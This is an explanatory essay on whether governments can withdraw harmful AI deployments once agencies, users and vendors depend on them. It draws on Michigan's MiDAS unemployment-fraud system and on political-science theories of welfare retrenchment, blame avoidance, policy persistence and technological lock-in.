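# Whether governments can reverse a harmful AI deployment once people depend on it

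## What counts as reversal, and who comes to depend on a deployment

Reversal of an AI deployment is a lasting government decision to end or sharply restrict an AI system already in regular use. Deployments include systems that public bodies run and systems that companies offer to the public. Reversal tends to get harder as people, agencies and firms arrange their work around a system. In Michigan, this began before the system was running. The state's unemployment agency laid off about 400 people, a third of its workforce, in 2012. A year later it switched on the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to find and judge benefit fraud, as Bridge Magazine reported in 2017. When most of the accusations proved false, many of the staff who might have checked them by hand had gone.

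Accounts differ on why the staff had gone. *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System* (Charette, 2018) lists cutting more than 400 jobs as one of the project's three aims. CNNMoney's *Michigan to lay off 400 unemployment workers* (2012) reported the state's explanation at the time, which was that unemployment had fallen and federal money for running the benefit had fallen with it. Michigan Public (2012) put the saving from the layoffs at about $35 million a year. Whatever the reason for the layoffs, a return to manual work meant finding both the people and the money again. MiDAS ran largely on programmed rules and was far simpler than a current AI model, but an agency that has lost its staff faces the same difficulty in abandoning either.

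### Forms of reversal

Governments can reverse a deployment in several ways, and Michigan tried most of them. Between October 2013 and September 2015, the agency used MiDAS to decide 40,195 fraud cases by algorithm alone, and 85 percent of those findings were wrong, according to Charette. Under pressure from the federal government and a lawsuit, the agency then stopped using MiDAS for purely automated findings but kept it for other work. This was a restriction, meaning that the government keeps the system but reduces its uses or users.

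The effect of a restriction depends on which parts of the system stay in use. Before September 2015, staff had some part in another 22,589 fraud cases, and 44 percent of those findings were also wrong. In 2020, when claims surged during the pandemic, the same system flagged 540,000 of 1.7 million for possible fraud, and Bridge Michigan found that the flags froze payments for weeks or months. Some of those claims may well have been fraudulent. But the 2015 restriction had dealt with automated fraud findings, while in 2020 a flag alone could stop payments.

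A pause suspends a system, or some of its effects, for a time, and counts as a reversal only if it becomes permanent. In January 2017 a federal judge ordered Michigan to suspend all collection from people accused of unemployment fraud and gave it 45 days to comply. Jason Doss, a Ford worker, told Bridge Magazine that the state was still taking a quarter of his pay in February.

Replacement means putting a different system in place of the old one. Michigan chose the consulting firm Deloitte to replace its unemployment system (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, *Unemployment agency chooses Deloitte to replace aging computer system*, 2022). The new platform, MiUI, went live on November 9, 2026, eleven years after the purely automated findings stopped. *Michigan rolls out new unemployment system* (Briscoe, 2026) describes it as a complete replacement. The agency closed its online, telephone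 and office services for a week to make the change. Claimants who had not certified their job searches before the shutdown risked delayed payments (Briscoe, *Michigan unemployment service to be down for a week beginning Monday afternoon*, 2026).

Full withdrawal means removing a system without having another system take over its automated task. Michigan never did this. One place can also withdraw a system completely while another keeps using it. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson et al., 2024) studied 40 algorithms that organisations had abandoned, most of them after deployment. One was PredPol, a crime-prediction product that dozens of American police departments used; some dropped it and others did not.

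Repair deals with decisions the system has already produced, through refunds, cancelled debts, reopened cases or damages. It can happen separately from withdrawal. While MiDAS was still running, Michigan refunded money to people it had wrongly accused, and in January 2024 a court approved a further $20 million for about 3,000 of them. Carr (2024) notes in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* that they had waited nearly nine years. A complete reversal includes repair, but repair alone is not enough because it leaves the next claimant exposed to the same error.

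The test of a reversal is whether the same kind of decision still reaches the same people through the same process, whatever the system is called. Michigan officials present MiUI as a way to automate routine procedures so that staff can spend their time on complicated claims. If the agency used it to issue fraud findings that no person had reviewed, Michigan would have restarted its 2013 deployment under a new name. If a person with enough time and authority decides each accusation, the harmful part has ended, even if the agency automates more of everything else. Officials have a reason to blur this difference, because they can answer critics by announcing a closure and still keep the savings if the function survives. A reversal also has to last before it counts, because stopped systems sometimes return.

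Research on abandoned systems uses a wider category than reversal. *To Build or Not to Build?* (Chappidi and Singh, 2026) defines abandonment as an organisation's decision to stop building or using an AI system, before or after deployment. Its review and case data show many motives unrelated to ethics, such as cost, missing expertise and changed priorities. An agency that drops a tool because nobody can maintain it has met little resistance, so its decision is little evidence of whether a government could remove a harmful tool that people wanted to keep. A count of abandoned systems therefore overstates how often governments have corrected harm.

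Reversal also depends on whether the system belongs to the government or a private company. A government can end its own system by giving an order to its officials, but it must then get the work done some other way, and the strongest resistance may come from inside the government. To force a private product off the market, it needs a legal power and should expect the company to contest the order in court. Customers who chose the product will also resist, but the government has no duty to supply a substitute. Ending a contracted system such as MiDAS, which involved the Colorado firm Fast Enterprises, means dealing with both an agency and a supplier.

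### Who would lose from a reversal

A dependent constituency consists of the people and organisations that would lose something if a deployment ended and that can act politically to keep it.

Users are the largest group that depends on a deployment, and many of them never chose the system. Nextgov's *Accessing Social Security disability benefits became harder in 2025, researchers find* (2026) describes research finding that people who call the US Social Security Administration, on the national line or at a local office, must now get past an AI system that often misinterprets what they say before they reach an employee. Removing it would help those callers if there were enough staff to answer; otherwise, they would have no way to get through. Users of a commercial chatbot would lose a product they chose, and the habits they have built around it, if it were withdrawn. The people a system harms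 can also depend on it. A Michigan worker falsely accused of fraud, for example, still needed the same agency's computers to pay the next claim.

If AI were removed, agencies would lose the capacity to do their work. An information technology official at the US Department of Agriculture said staff cuts had made it "untenable" to keep a human in the loop, meaning a person who checks what an AI system produces (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). The US tax agency cut more than a quarter of its workforce in 2025 and now wants to become "AI-first" (Heckman, 2026, *Tax chief pushes 'AI-first IRS' to get more out of agency's workforce*). States will have more work from 2027, when Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, and the food-aid programme SNAP will require more frequent eligibility checks. *States are embracing AI to help manage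 safety-net programs* (Axios, 2026) found that states are giving some of that work to AI instead of to employees. Each task given to AI adds to the backlog that the remaining employees would inherit if the system were removed. Employees who have already been dismissed have the most to gain from a reversal, but they have moved to other jobs and no longer have a say inside the agency.

Charities can put themselves in the same position. Johnson and colleagues give the example of the US National Eating Disorders Association, which fired its hotline staff shortly before activists showed that its chatbot, Tessa, was giving harmful advice.

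Vendors would lose contract income, and their investors would lose the profits they expected from it. MiDAS cost Michigan more than $44 million. Vendors' interests differ, because replacing a system takes a contract from one firm and gives a new one to another, as Deloitte's role in Michigan shows. If a government withdraws a system without replacing it, no vendor gains a contract.

Other businesses build on top of a deployment. Michigan's system held records on nearly 1.9 million workers whose employers used outside payroll companies, and such companies must rework their own software whenever the state changes its system. A company whose only product is an interface to someone else's AI model is far more exposed, because it would have nothing left to sell if the model were withdrawn.

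Towns and state governments can also come to depend on a deployment's revenue. Towns that tax a data centre, or whose residents work for an AI company, would lose income if the business shrank. Michigan charged people accused of fraud four times the disputed sum, and the agency's funds rose from about $3 million to more than $69 million in just over a year. Charette writes that the surplus helped cover state spending, and that the agency defended MiDAS against warnings from its own staff while the money came in.

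Practical dependence and political organisation do not always go together. Social Security callers depend heavily on the telephone system, but they have no association to defend or oppose it. An investor in an AI company may pay for lobbyists without ever using the product. People who depend on a programme can also become organised over time. As the United States expanded pensions for Union veterans after the Civil War, membership of their association, the Grand Army of the Republic, grew, and it set up a committee in Washington to press for more. People harmed by a system can organise against it. In Michigan, lawyers for the accused brought the lawsuits, and Steve Gray, a law professor, co-wrote a complaint to the US Department of Labor in 2015.

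The distinction matters because practical dependence can stop a reversal without any lobbying. An official who has nobody to process next week's claims will keep the system running, whatever anyone thinks of it. Spare staff or a working fallback would remove that obstacle but would do little about a well-funded industry association.

### The Collingridge dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, gave the best-known account of why people come to depend on a technology before they understand its harms. A society can avoid those harms only if it knows about them and is able to change the technology. Early on, change is easy, but too little is known about the effects to justify it. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) quotes his description of the later stage: "by the time these consequences are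 apparent, control has become costly and slow".

Collingridge claimed only that controlling a technology late is expensive and slow, not that it is impossible, and he proposed remedies. He wanted decision-makers to keep several technical options open, to prefer technologies whose errors they could correct, and to manage entrenchment, the process by which other parts of society adjust to a technology until changing it would disrupt them too. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, gives a more political explanation for why late control is difficult. Groups with an interest in the technology's survival gather around it and obstruct control.

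The same article argues that experience has refuted the most extreme form of the dilemma. Industrial democracies reduced pollution from cars after millions were already on the road, and they managed many other hazards in the same way, especially when a new technology caused harm through a familiar mechanism such as air pollution. This is good evidence that late control is possible, but weaker evidence about reversal, because drivers kept their cars. The article also finds that risks are harder to manage when they come from diffuse and weakly defined capabilities. That description fits general-purpose AI better than it fits cars.

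Gray said that people inside the Michigan agency were telling him in 2014, within about a year of the launch, that the computer's decisions were a problem. The purely automated findings ended in 2015, and the system itself ended in 2026. The useful time for a government to act is the correction window, the period when harm is well enough established to justify reversal and dependence is still low enough to permit it. A deployment may never have such a period. If a whole agency comes to rely on a system in its first month, dependence may become too high for reversal before anyone has counted the errors.

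### Policy feedback, retrenchment and lock-in

Political scientists have studied a similar problem in public programmes for decades, and three of their terms also apply to AI deployments. Policy feedback is the effect an existing policy has on later politics through the interests, habits and expectations it creates. This feedback often strengthens the policy, as it did for a time with the veterans' pensions, but it can also be self-undermining, meaning that it reduces support for the policy. MiDAS had both effects. It brought in money that the agency wanted to keep, but it also produced tens of thousands of false accusations, which led to lawsuits and public anger.

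Much of the evidence on how voters and organised groups respond to losses comes from retrenchment, which means cutting or ending a benefit or programme that people already receive. Applying this evidence to AI deployments takes some care. An unemployed worker values the payment and may not care about the software that calculates it, so removing the software may not feel like a loss unless the payment arrives late. A popular chatbot is closer to a benefit, because its users value the chatbot itself.

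Lock-in occurs when an arrangement is so difficult or expensive to leave that it persists even when a better one exists. The obstacle may be technical, such as having to move years of claimant records to a new platform, or it may be that other people have made commitments expecting the arrangement to continue. Either obstacle can keep the old system in place even if nobody campaigns for it.

Three answers to the main question draw on these ideas, and past cases can help test them. The first is that dependent groups block reversal. People fight losses harder than they pursue gains, and politicians who fear blame leave the deployment alone, an argument with roots in the work of Paul Pierson and R. Kent Weaver on welfare cuts. If this is right, harmful systems with large, organised followings should survive even after the harm is public. The second is that governments can correct harm afterwards,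 because visible damage also creates opponents, who can win through courts, regulators and elections. In that case, a fair number of those systems should fall. The third is that the outcome depends on terms set before deployment, such as an expiry date, a power of recall or a fallback kept in working order, more than on the size of the opposition to reversal when it is attempted. If so, deployments with similar harms and followings should end differently depending on what officials arranged at the start.

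## The case that dependent groups block reversal

The first answer is that governments find it harder to withdraw a benefit than to introduce one. People mostly welcome a new benefit. If the government later withdraws it, the people who lose will object, and by then there are more of them and someone probably represents them. If AI deployments follow the same pattern, proof of harm will often arrive too late, because the people who would lose from a reversal will already be strong enough to stop it.

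### Pierson's argument from welfare cuts

Paul Pierson, an American political scientist, developed this argument about welfare states. In *The New Politics of the Welfare State*, Pierson (1996) argued that the politics of cutting a programme differ from the politics of building one. Growth had slowed in the 1970s, the cost of mature social programmes had risen, and conservatives who wanted to cut them had won power in several rich democracies. Trade unions, which had pushed for many of the programmes, were losing strength. Pierson thought it was a mistake to conclude from the unions' decline that the welfare state would shrink too.

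He argued that a benefit cut imposes a definite and often immediate loss on a particular group, while the gain to everyone else is small and uncertain. A pensioner who loses a tenth of her income will notice, while a taxpayer who saves a few dollars a year may not. The pensioner therefore has more reason to act, and she is also more likely to belong to an organisation that tells her what the government is planning.

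Negativity bias, the tendency to react more strongly to a loss than to a gain of the same size, makes the imbalance worse. Pierson drew on experiments by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky in which people took bigger risks to avoid becoming worse off than to become better off. American election studies found that disliking a candidate was more likely than liking one to make people vote or desert their usual party. So a government that cut pensions would probably lose votes, even if taxpayers gained as much as pensioners lost.

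Finally, Pierson argued that social programmes came before the groups that defended them, and helped to create those groups. By the late 1980s the American Association of Retired Persons (AARP) had 28 million members and a staff of 1,300, more than a hundred of whom worked on legislation. The people who provided the services also had a stake, and in many countries nearly half the electorate received either a benefit or a wage from the welfare state. Even people who had not organised had some influence, because politicians knew that a rival could mobilise them at the next election.

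Pierson tested the argument on Britain, the United States, Germany and Sweden, and Sweden is the most striking case. Unemployment, counting people on government work schemes, rose from 3 percent in 1989 to over 12 percent in 1993, and the budget deficit passed 14 percent of national output. A centre-right coalition held office from 1991 to 1994, with both a motive and an excuse for drastic cuts. It lowered unemployment benefit from 90 to 80 percent of previous earnings, made people wait longer for unemployment and sickness benefits, and raised the retirement age from 65 to 66. But it kept the structure of the programmes and sought the agreement of the Social Democrats and the unions. The Social Democrats then won the 1994 election on a platform of closing the deficit mainly through taxes.

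Margaret Thatcher's government ran one of Europe's most centralised political systems for over a decade, yet it mostly just trimmed the British welfare state, apart from radical changes to public housing. Pierson suggested that centralised power let ministers make cuts but also made it clear to voters whom to blame for them.

Pierson studied only four countries, and researchers have since tested whether voters punish cuts as reliably as he assumed. But his cases were hard tests of his argument, because they included two governments ideologically committed to cutting and two countries under severe budget pressure.

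In his account, Britain could cut its earnings-related pensions more deeply than Germany, Sweden and the United States because its scheme dated only from 1975. The other three had mature schemes, which they could change only gradually. Most public pensions use today's contributions to pay today's pensioners, so a switch to private saving would force one generation to pay for both its parents' retirement and its own. An agency that wants to leave an AI system faces a similar but smaller cost, because it has to keep paying for the system while it hires and trains the people who will take over.

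In another respect, reversing an AI deployment could be harder than cutting a benefit, because ending a system that has replaced staff requires administrative capacity. Pierson observed that closing offices and reducing payments do not require much of it.

### Avoiding blame

Pierson explains politicians' behavior by their fear of punishment, an idea he took partly from R. Kent Weaver. In *The Politics of Blame Avoidance*, Weaver (1986) argued that politicians care more about avoiding blame for unpopular acts than about taking credit for popular ones. He attributed this to voters' negativity bias, which applies to losses they fear as well as losses they have suffered.

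Weaver described several strategies that follow from this, and a minister responsible for a harmful but popular AI system could use any of them. She could practise what he called agenda limitation by never commissioning the audit that would force a decision. She could pass the buck by leaving the decision to a regulator, or scapegoat the vendor. If opinion turned, she could jump on the bandwagon and denounce a system she had previously defended. All but the last tend to leave the system running, at least for a while.

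Weaver also noted that politicians sometimes give up discretion even when keeping it would let them claim credit. An official who wants a deployment to end, but does not want to be the one to end it, might welcome a rule that makes the decision automatic.

Politicians who do want to impose losses can make them less costly, and Pierson listed the main ways:

- They can divide the beneficiaries, so that one group keeps its benefit while another loses.
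- They can compensate the groups that matter most politically.
- They can make the effects hard to detect, or make it hard for voters to trace the effects back to a decision.
- They can bring the opposition into the agreement, so that no rival is free to exploit the anger.

These methods work better for AI systems that the public doesn't use directly. An agency could lower the weight that caseworkers give to a risk score and few people outside the office would know, but millions of people would notice the removal of a chatbot they open every morning. On this reasoning, governments should find it easier to reverse back-office systems than consumer products, even if the back-office systems do more harm.

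Quiet methods also tend to produce small changes. Pierson found that governments used crises to trim programmes, but needed the opposition's help to make the crisis believable, which ruled out radical changes. The AI equivalent would be a restriction, such as a new age limit or a ban on one use, presented as a way of saving the product. That may be enough to deal with the harm, unless the harm comes from the system's main function.

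Blame avoidance can also lead ministers to withdraw a system. A minister who fears blame will act quickly if the newspapers are full of the system's victims and its users are silent. The argument that dependent groups block reversal therefore also has to explain why the users' side would grow stronger over time.

### Why people pay more to keep what they have adapted to

Policies are usually said to persist because interest groups form around them and defend them. The economists Stephen Coate and Stephen Morris thought this explanation was incomplete. If farmers can organise well enough to defend a subsidy, they could presumably have organised well enough to win it. The subsidy's introduction by an earlier government would then not explain why it exists today, because farmers would have won it by now anyway.

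Coate and Morris (1995), in *Policy Persistence*, proposed a mechanism in which a policy's past does affect whether it survives. People spend money and effort to benefit from a policy, and are then willing to pay more to keep it. Their example is a tariff on imports. Manufacturers respond by retooling to make goods for the protected home market. They cannot recover the cost of retooling, and they would have to pay again to return to exporting. Once they have retooled, lobbying for the tariff is worth the expense, even if it wasn't before.

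Suppose an AI tool is worth 30 to its users once they have adapted to it, and adapting costs them 20 in training and new equipment. Before they adapt, they would give up at most 10 to keep the tool available. Afterwards, they have already spent the 20 and would have to spend another 20 to return to their old methods, so they would give up as much as 50. The tool also harms other people, and removing it is worth 35 to the public. Removing it therefore produces a net gain of 25 before users adapt but a net loss of 15 afterwards, even though the harm is the same.

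In general, if using the tool is worth *b* to users and switching in either direction costs them *s*, they will pay up to *b* − *s* for it before they adapt and up to *b* + *s* to keep it afterwards. The difference is 2*s*, as in Coate and Morris's model.

With these numbers, late removal would be a bad idea even without lobbying, because it would destroy 50 to save 35, so the government's mistake was to wait. Lobbying makes a difference when the harm is larger, as in the second case in this table.

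| | Before users adapt | After users adapt |
|---|---|---|
| Most that users would give up to keep the tool | 10 | 50 |
| Net gain from removal if the harm is 35 | 25 | −15 |
| Net gain from removal if the harm is 60 | 50 | 10 |

If the harm is 60, removal is the right decision at both dates. But suppose the official in charge values a dollar of campaign contributions as much as a dollar of net gain to society. Early on, users can offer at most 10 to stop a removal worth 50 to society, so they fail. Later they can offer up to 50 to stop a removal worth 10, so they succeed. Adaptation has strengthened the users and weakened the public case for removal, because their larger losses now count against it.

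Compensation would solve the problem only in the second case, where the government gains 60 by removing the tool, so it can pay users 50 and still come out ahead. In the first case it gains only 35, which would not cover the payment.

In Coate and Morris's two-period model, a policy can benefit the public in the first period only, while its cost recurs for as long as it lasts. Since the policy will persist, the public should want it only if the benefit is more than twice the cost of a single period. A government that understands this may refuse a useful temporary measure because it does not trust its successors to end it. An emergency AI system for clearing a backlog could be such a measure.

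The model assumes that only the firm can lobby, because each citizen's share of the harm is too small to be worth organising over. Coate and Morris acknowledged that their result would fail without this assumption, since organised citizens would outbid the firm whenever the policy did more harm than good. They also assumed that the politician's willingness to trade public welfare for private gain stays fixed, but voters who disliked the policy might elect someone less willing to make that trade.

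The size of the switching cost, *s*, matters just as much. If *s* is zero, past adoption has no effect on later politics. A person who can move to a rival chatbot in an afternoon has a switching cost close to zero, while a hospital that has rebuilt its records and staffing around one system has a very large one. The mechanism predicts strong resistance where organisations have reorganised around a system, and fairly weak resistance where many individuals have only formed a habit.

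### When nobody knows who will benefit

People may also oppose a reversal that would leave most of them better off. *Resistance to Reform* (Fernandez and Rodrik, 1991) shows how this can happen even when voters are rational and risk-neutral. The paper focuses on trade reform, but its reasoning also applies to other policy changes.

In their example, scaled up to a hundred voters, forty people work in an industry that a reform will certainly help, and each will gain 20. The other sixty work in an industry that will shrink. Twenty of them will move to the growing industry and also gain 20 each, while the remaining forty will lose 20 each. Sixty people gain and forty lose, so the reform would pass easily if everyone knew in advance whether they would gain or lose.

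But the sixty do not know which twenty of them will gain. Each has a one in three chance of gaining 20 and a two in three chance of losing 20, an average loss of about 6.7. All sixty therefore vote against the reform, and it fails by sixty votes to forty. Because the reform is never enacted, nobody learns that it would have been popular.

Uncertainty can also lead people to adopt a bad reform. In a second example, ten people are sure to gain and each of the other ninety expects to gain a little on average, so everyone votes in favour. Afterwards, seventy of the ninety turn out to have lost. Fernandez and Rodrik pointed out that rejecting a good reform is the longer-lasting mistake. The seventy now know that they have lost and can vote to repeal the reform, while people who rejected a good reform have learned nothing new. Over time, this difference favours whatever is already in place.

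Once an AI system is deployed, it becomes part of the status quo, so uncertainty about who would gain from a change works against removing the system rather than against adopting it. Suppose an agency proposes to replace an AI system with human caseworkers. Some of its current staff would get better jobs and others would have to move or retrain, but none of them can tell in advance which group they will be in. They may all oppose the change, including those who would have benefited.

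The second example gives some hope to people who want reversal, because when most people welcome a deployment and then suffer from it, they can see the mistake. Ciccone (2004), in a comment also called *Resistance to Reform*, gave a reason to doubt that repeal would follow. A reform encourages people to move into the activities it rewards. Once they have moved, they will vote to keep it, even if they would have rejected it at the start with full knowledge of its effects. This mechanism is close to Coate and Morris's but works through votes instead of contributions. A translator who has retrained to edit machine output might have voted against machine translation at the start and still oppose removing it now.

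There is some historical evidence that people who oppose a change can quickly come to resist its reversal. Fernandez and Rodrik cited the opening of trade in Taiwan and South Korea in the early 1960s, Chile in the 1970s and Turkey in the 1980s. In all four countries, business opposed the reforms and later became their firmest defender. Authoritarian governments had imposed the reforms, so we can learn little from these cases about how a democracy would have overcome the initial opposition.

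### Increasing returns and their critics

Users' choices also affect one another, because many technologies become more useful as more people adopt them. Engineers learn from experience, costs fall with scale, and other firms build compatible products. Economists call these effects increasing returns.

Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989) models competition between two technologies that become more valuable as more people use them. In a simple version, half of all buyers value tool A at 10 and tool B at 5, and the other half do the reverse. Each existing user of a tool adds 1 to its value. If A happens to get six users ahead, even the buyers who prefer B will choose A. A's lead can then only grow, so which tool wins depends on who happened to buy first.

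The technology that wins out may be the worse one in the long run. Arthur concluded that the economy can become locked in to a path that is not necessarily efficient, and that ordinary taxes and subsidies may not easily shift it. Expectations can strengthen the lock-in, because people prefer to adopt what they think others will adopt. If a harmful AI system were locked in this way, a government would achieve little by persuading some users to leave while the rest stayed.

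The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed how often this happens. Their 1995 paper, *Path Dependence, Lock-in, and History*, distinguished three situations that people tend to conflate when they speak of "lock-in". In the first, history shapes an outcome without doing any harm. In the second, people regret a choice that was reasonable given what they knew. In the third, they are stuck with a choice although a better one is known and within reach. Only the third is an error that somebody could have corrected, and Liebowitz and Margolis thought markets were quite good at correcting such errors.

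Liebowitz and Margolis disputed the best-known examples of path dependence. Economists had often presented the QWERTY keyboard as an inferior layout that survived only because typists had learned it. In *The Fable of the Keys*, Liebowitz and Margolis re-examined typing experiments and the early competition between keyboards, and found virtually no evidence that QWERTY was worse than its rival, the Dvorak layout. They also cited video recorders. Sony's Betamax reached the market two years before VHS, but VHS offered longer recording times and quickly overtook it. Dr. Dobb's, a magazine for programmers, quotes them as calling this "the exact opposite of the predictions of path dependence".

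This is a good objection to the claim that early adoption makes a technology permanent. A harmful AI product could lose its users to a better rival without any government action, and a person who relies on one chatbot may depend on chatbots in general more than on that one. But VHS won because buyers preferred it, and buyers have much less reason to abandon a product that harms somebody else. An employer who likes a hiring tool will not drop it for wrongly rejecting applicants unless those errors also cost the employer money. A person claiming unemployment benefits cannot switch to another agency. Many of the reasons for reversing an AI deployment concern errors that the customer does not feel, so competition will not correct them.

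### How writers on AI extend the argument

Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, applies Arthur's idea to people who give work to AI systems. Checking an AI's output takes time, and a person who skips the check usually faces no consequences. Each user settles into a routine that suits them. If everyone does this, the general standard of accuracy falls, and no individual can restore it by being careful alone. Hila treats this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person's best choice leaves everyone worse off.

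The paper also borrows political theorist Langdon Winner's term "reverse adaptation" for cases where people adjust their goals to fit their tools. An agency might start using software to find fraud and end up defining fraud as whatever the software can detect. Officials could then find it hard even to describe what a return to the old process would involve. Hila does not regard any of this as permanent. Users change their behaviour when errors become frequent enough, and shared norms or institutional rules can lead a whole group to change. The work is a theoretical model, so it shows how lock-in could arise but not how common it is.

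Other writers worry more about governments than about users. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that states and economies have served people partly because they needed them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does that work, institutions have less reason to respond to what people want. This can happen without anyone seizing power, because each firm or ministry makes a sensible local decision to use AI, and those that refuse fall behind. The effects also reinforce one another, since companies that grow rich from AI can spend the money to shape laws and public opinion.

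Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine make a related argument in their essay series *The Intelligence Curse* (2025). The title refers to the resource curse, the tendency of some oil-rich governments to neglect their citizens because the state's income does not depend on what they do. A government that got most of its revenue from AI could neglect its citizens in the same way, because it would have little reason to invest in them. It would also have a strong reason to protect the source of that revenue.

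These arguments change which group is dependent. In Pierson's account, politicians who want to cut welfare programs hold back because they fear voters. In *Gradual Disempowerment* and *The Intelligence Curse*, the state itself depends on AI, and voters who want a reversal have lost much of their bargaining power. Michigan's unemployment agency is a very small example, since it defended MiDAS while the penalties were adding money to its funds.

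Both works describe a future in which AI has replaced most human labour, which has not happened in any country. Governments still raise most of their money from people's wages and spending, so they still have a reason to care about the public. Institutions also matter. Norway had a strong democracy before it found oil, and kept it afterwards. The fiscal argument becomes more convincing as AI's share of public revenue grows, and it may already partly apply to a town that depends on a single data centre.

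### Where the comparison with benefits is weak

Pierson studied pensions and unemployment benefits, which people receive by legal right. Most AI products are sold commercially. A chatbot customer has a contract that the company can usually change, and she may already have seen the company retire models or raise prices. She may still be angry if a government takes the product away, but her claim on the government is weaker than that of someone who paid contributions for forty years in return for a promised pension.

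Substitutes weaken the comparison further. Someone who loses one AI product can often switch to another, but a retired person who loses a state pension cannot sign up for another state's. A government that withdraws one harmful product from a competitive market may therefore impose a fairly small loss. The loss is much larger, and Pierson's argument applies with more force, if the government bans a whole category or the product has no close rival.

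Pierson's theory may also not fit the people who depend on an AI product. His pensioners each have a lot at stake, but many chatbot users each have only a little, which makes them more like his taxpayers. The company, its investors and the businesses that have built on its product have the concentrated interest. They can afford lobbyists, but they have few votes, and a politician may gain something by opposing them. They are most powerful when they can get their users to support them.

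When the AI system is used inside government, people usually have a legal right to the payment, not to the software, so officials can present a reversal as an improvement in service.

These differences weaken Coate and Morris's mechanism less than Pierson's, because theirs doesn't depend on entitlement. They considered the idea that groups fight hardest to keep what they feel entitled to. They found it plausible in some cases but hard to use for prediction, since it is rarely clear what people regard as the status quo. Their own account requires only that people have made an investment they cannot recover. A firm that has dismissed its bookkeepers and bought an AI accounting system has made such an investment, whether or not any law gives it a right to the system.

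The argument's most serious weakness is that the people who would gain from a reversal may organise too. In Pierson's account, those who would gain from a cut are taxpayers, who are numerous and each lose so little to a generous pension every year that they barely notice. A harmful AI deployment can have victims who each lose a great deal and know exactly what caused it, so Pierson's reasons for expecting pensioners to organise also apply to them. A Michigan worker falsely accused of fraud, for example, could lose a quarter of his pay, which gave him a strong reason to find a lawyer.

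## The case that governments can correct harm after deployment

The second answer is that if the people a deployment harms fight as hard as Pierson's pensioners did, the deployment will gain opponents as well as users, and politicians will have a reason to act. Officials then would not need to foresee every harm. They could let people use a system, watch what happened and withdraw it if the results were bad.

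### How a policy creates its own opponents

Research on policy feedback has focused on programmes that strengthened their own support. In *Policy Feedback and Policy Change* (2010), Jacobs and Weaver argued that negative feedback was probably very common too. They later described three ways a policy can undermine itself.

A policy can impose losses that organised groups did not expect, and these groups already have staff, money and lawyers they can use to oppose it. In *Limiting Policy Backlash*, the American political scientist Eric Patashnik (2019) notes that American business mobilised in the 1970s against the rapid growth of federal regulation. With AI, a doctors' association might welcome software that approves treatments quickly, then turn against it when the software starts denying payment for treatments its members have already given.

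Politicians and other leaders can also exploit voters' fear of loss. In 1988 Congress added prescription drugs to Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans. President Reagan had insisted that older people pay for the new benefit themselves, so the law charged the richest of them up to $800 extra. Opponents falsely claimed that everyone would pay the full $800. Patashnik and Zelizer (2013), in *The Struggle to Remake Politics*, report that support collapsed, even among the poorer older people who stood to gain most. Congress repealed the law about a year later.

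A policy can also lose support because people see a better alternative. Congress created Social Security, the American public pension, in 1935 and began taxing wages for it in 1937, but did not plan to pay pensions until 1942. A separate programme for poor older people was already paying out, and it became more popular. Congress responded in 1939 by moving the first pensions forward to 1940 and making them more generous. Social Security's supporters still feared for its survival in the mid-1940s, and Congress strengthened it again in 1950. Defenders of an established programme can therefore respond to an alternative by improving the programme, and the vendor of a harmful AI system could do the same if a safer rival appeared.

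These examples show that support for a policy can collapse quickly, but not necessarily because the policy is harmful. Congress repealed the Medicare law largely because of a false claim about who would pay. In the 1970s, the US government required new cars to have a device that stopped the engine from starting until the driver had buckled up. Drivers hated it, and Congress soon ended the requirement, although seat belts save lives. A government that can reverse unpopular AI deployments may still leave harmful ones in place if their users are happy.

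### When the people harmed see a loss

Negativity bias helps whoever feels they are losing something. The people harmed by a deployment have already suffered a loss, while its users may not feel one until somebody proposes to take the deployment away. At first, the victims may therefore be the only people angry enough to act.

Feedback can come from a policy's burdens as well as its benefits. *When and How New Policy Creates New Politics* followed the same Americans from 2010 to 2014 to study their reactions to the Affordable Care Act, the health insurance law known as Obamacare. It aimed to test whether the law's taxes and restrictions on behaviour, as well as its benefits, affected opinion. Patashnik and Zelizer describe one such case, in which millions of people learned that the law would cancel their existing insurance plans, and the government apologised and let them keep the plans for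 another year.

Loss aversion can also help a policy survive. Mettler, Jacobs and Zhu, in *Policy Threat, Partisanship, and the Case of the Affordable Care Act*, argue that a threat to a policy draws attention to it and makes people fear losing it, which can build support even when the parties are bitterly divided. If a government announces months in advance that it will withdraw a chatbot, users may therefore have both a reason and the time to organise against the withdrawal.

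Whether people see a harm as a loss depends on what they had before. A claimant notices when her benefit stops, but a job applicant whom a hiring tool wrongly rejects never had the job, and will probably assume that someone better got it. On this reasoning, governments should face pressure sooner when an AI system takes something away than when it denies people something new, even if the two errors do equal harm.

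Patashnik uses "backlash" to mean a strong reaction in which people or organisations mobilise against a policy, weaken its supporters and make it less likely to last or expand. Material loss can trigger backlash, and so can the belief that a policy fails to respect a group's values or standing in society. Teachers might therefore oppose an AI tutor because they thought it demeaned their work, even if it threatened nobody's salary.

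Patashnik thinks backlash is a particular danger for policies that serve scattered, marginalised or badly organised people, such as consumers and people on low incomes. They may lack the incentive or the means to defend a policy, while its opponents have both. A free AI product that benefits many users a little could be vulnerable in the same way to opposition from a few publishers or a trade union with a lot to lose. By the same reasoning, backlash should be less of a danger to an AI system that benefits an agency and its vendor at the expense of welfare claimants, because the beneficiaries are organised and the opponents are not.

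### Why some deployments will have few defenders

The argument that dependent groups block reversal holds only if such groups form. Patashnik and Zelizer collected cases in which they did not form or were too weak to matter.

One cause is that politicians spread benefits too thinly. The Model Cities programme of the 1960s was meant to test whether intensive aid could break the cycle of poverty in about a dozen distressed cities. To win votes in Congress, its sponsors made 227 congressional districts eligible without increasing the total budget. No district received enough for people there to care much about the programme, and within a few years the government merged it into another.

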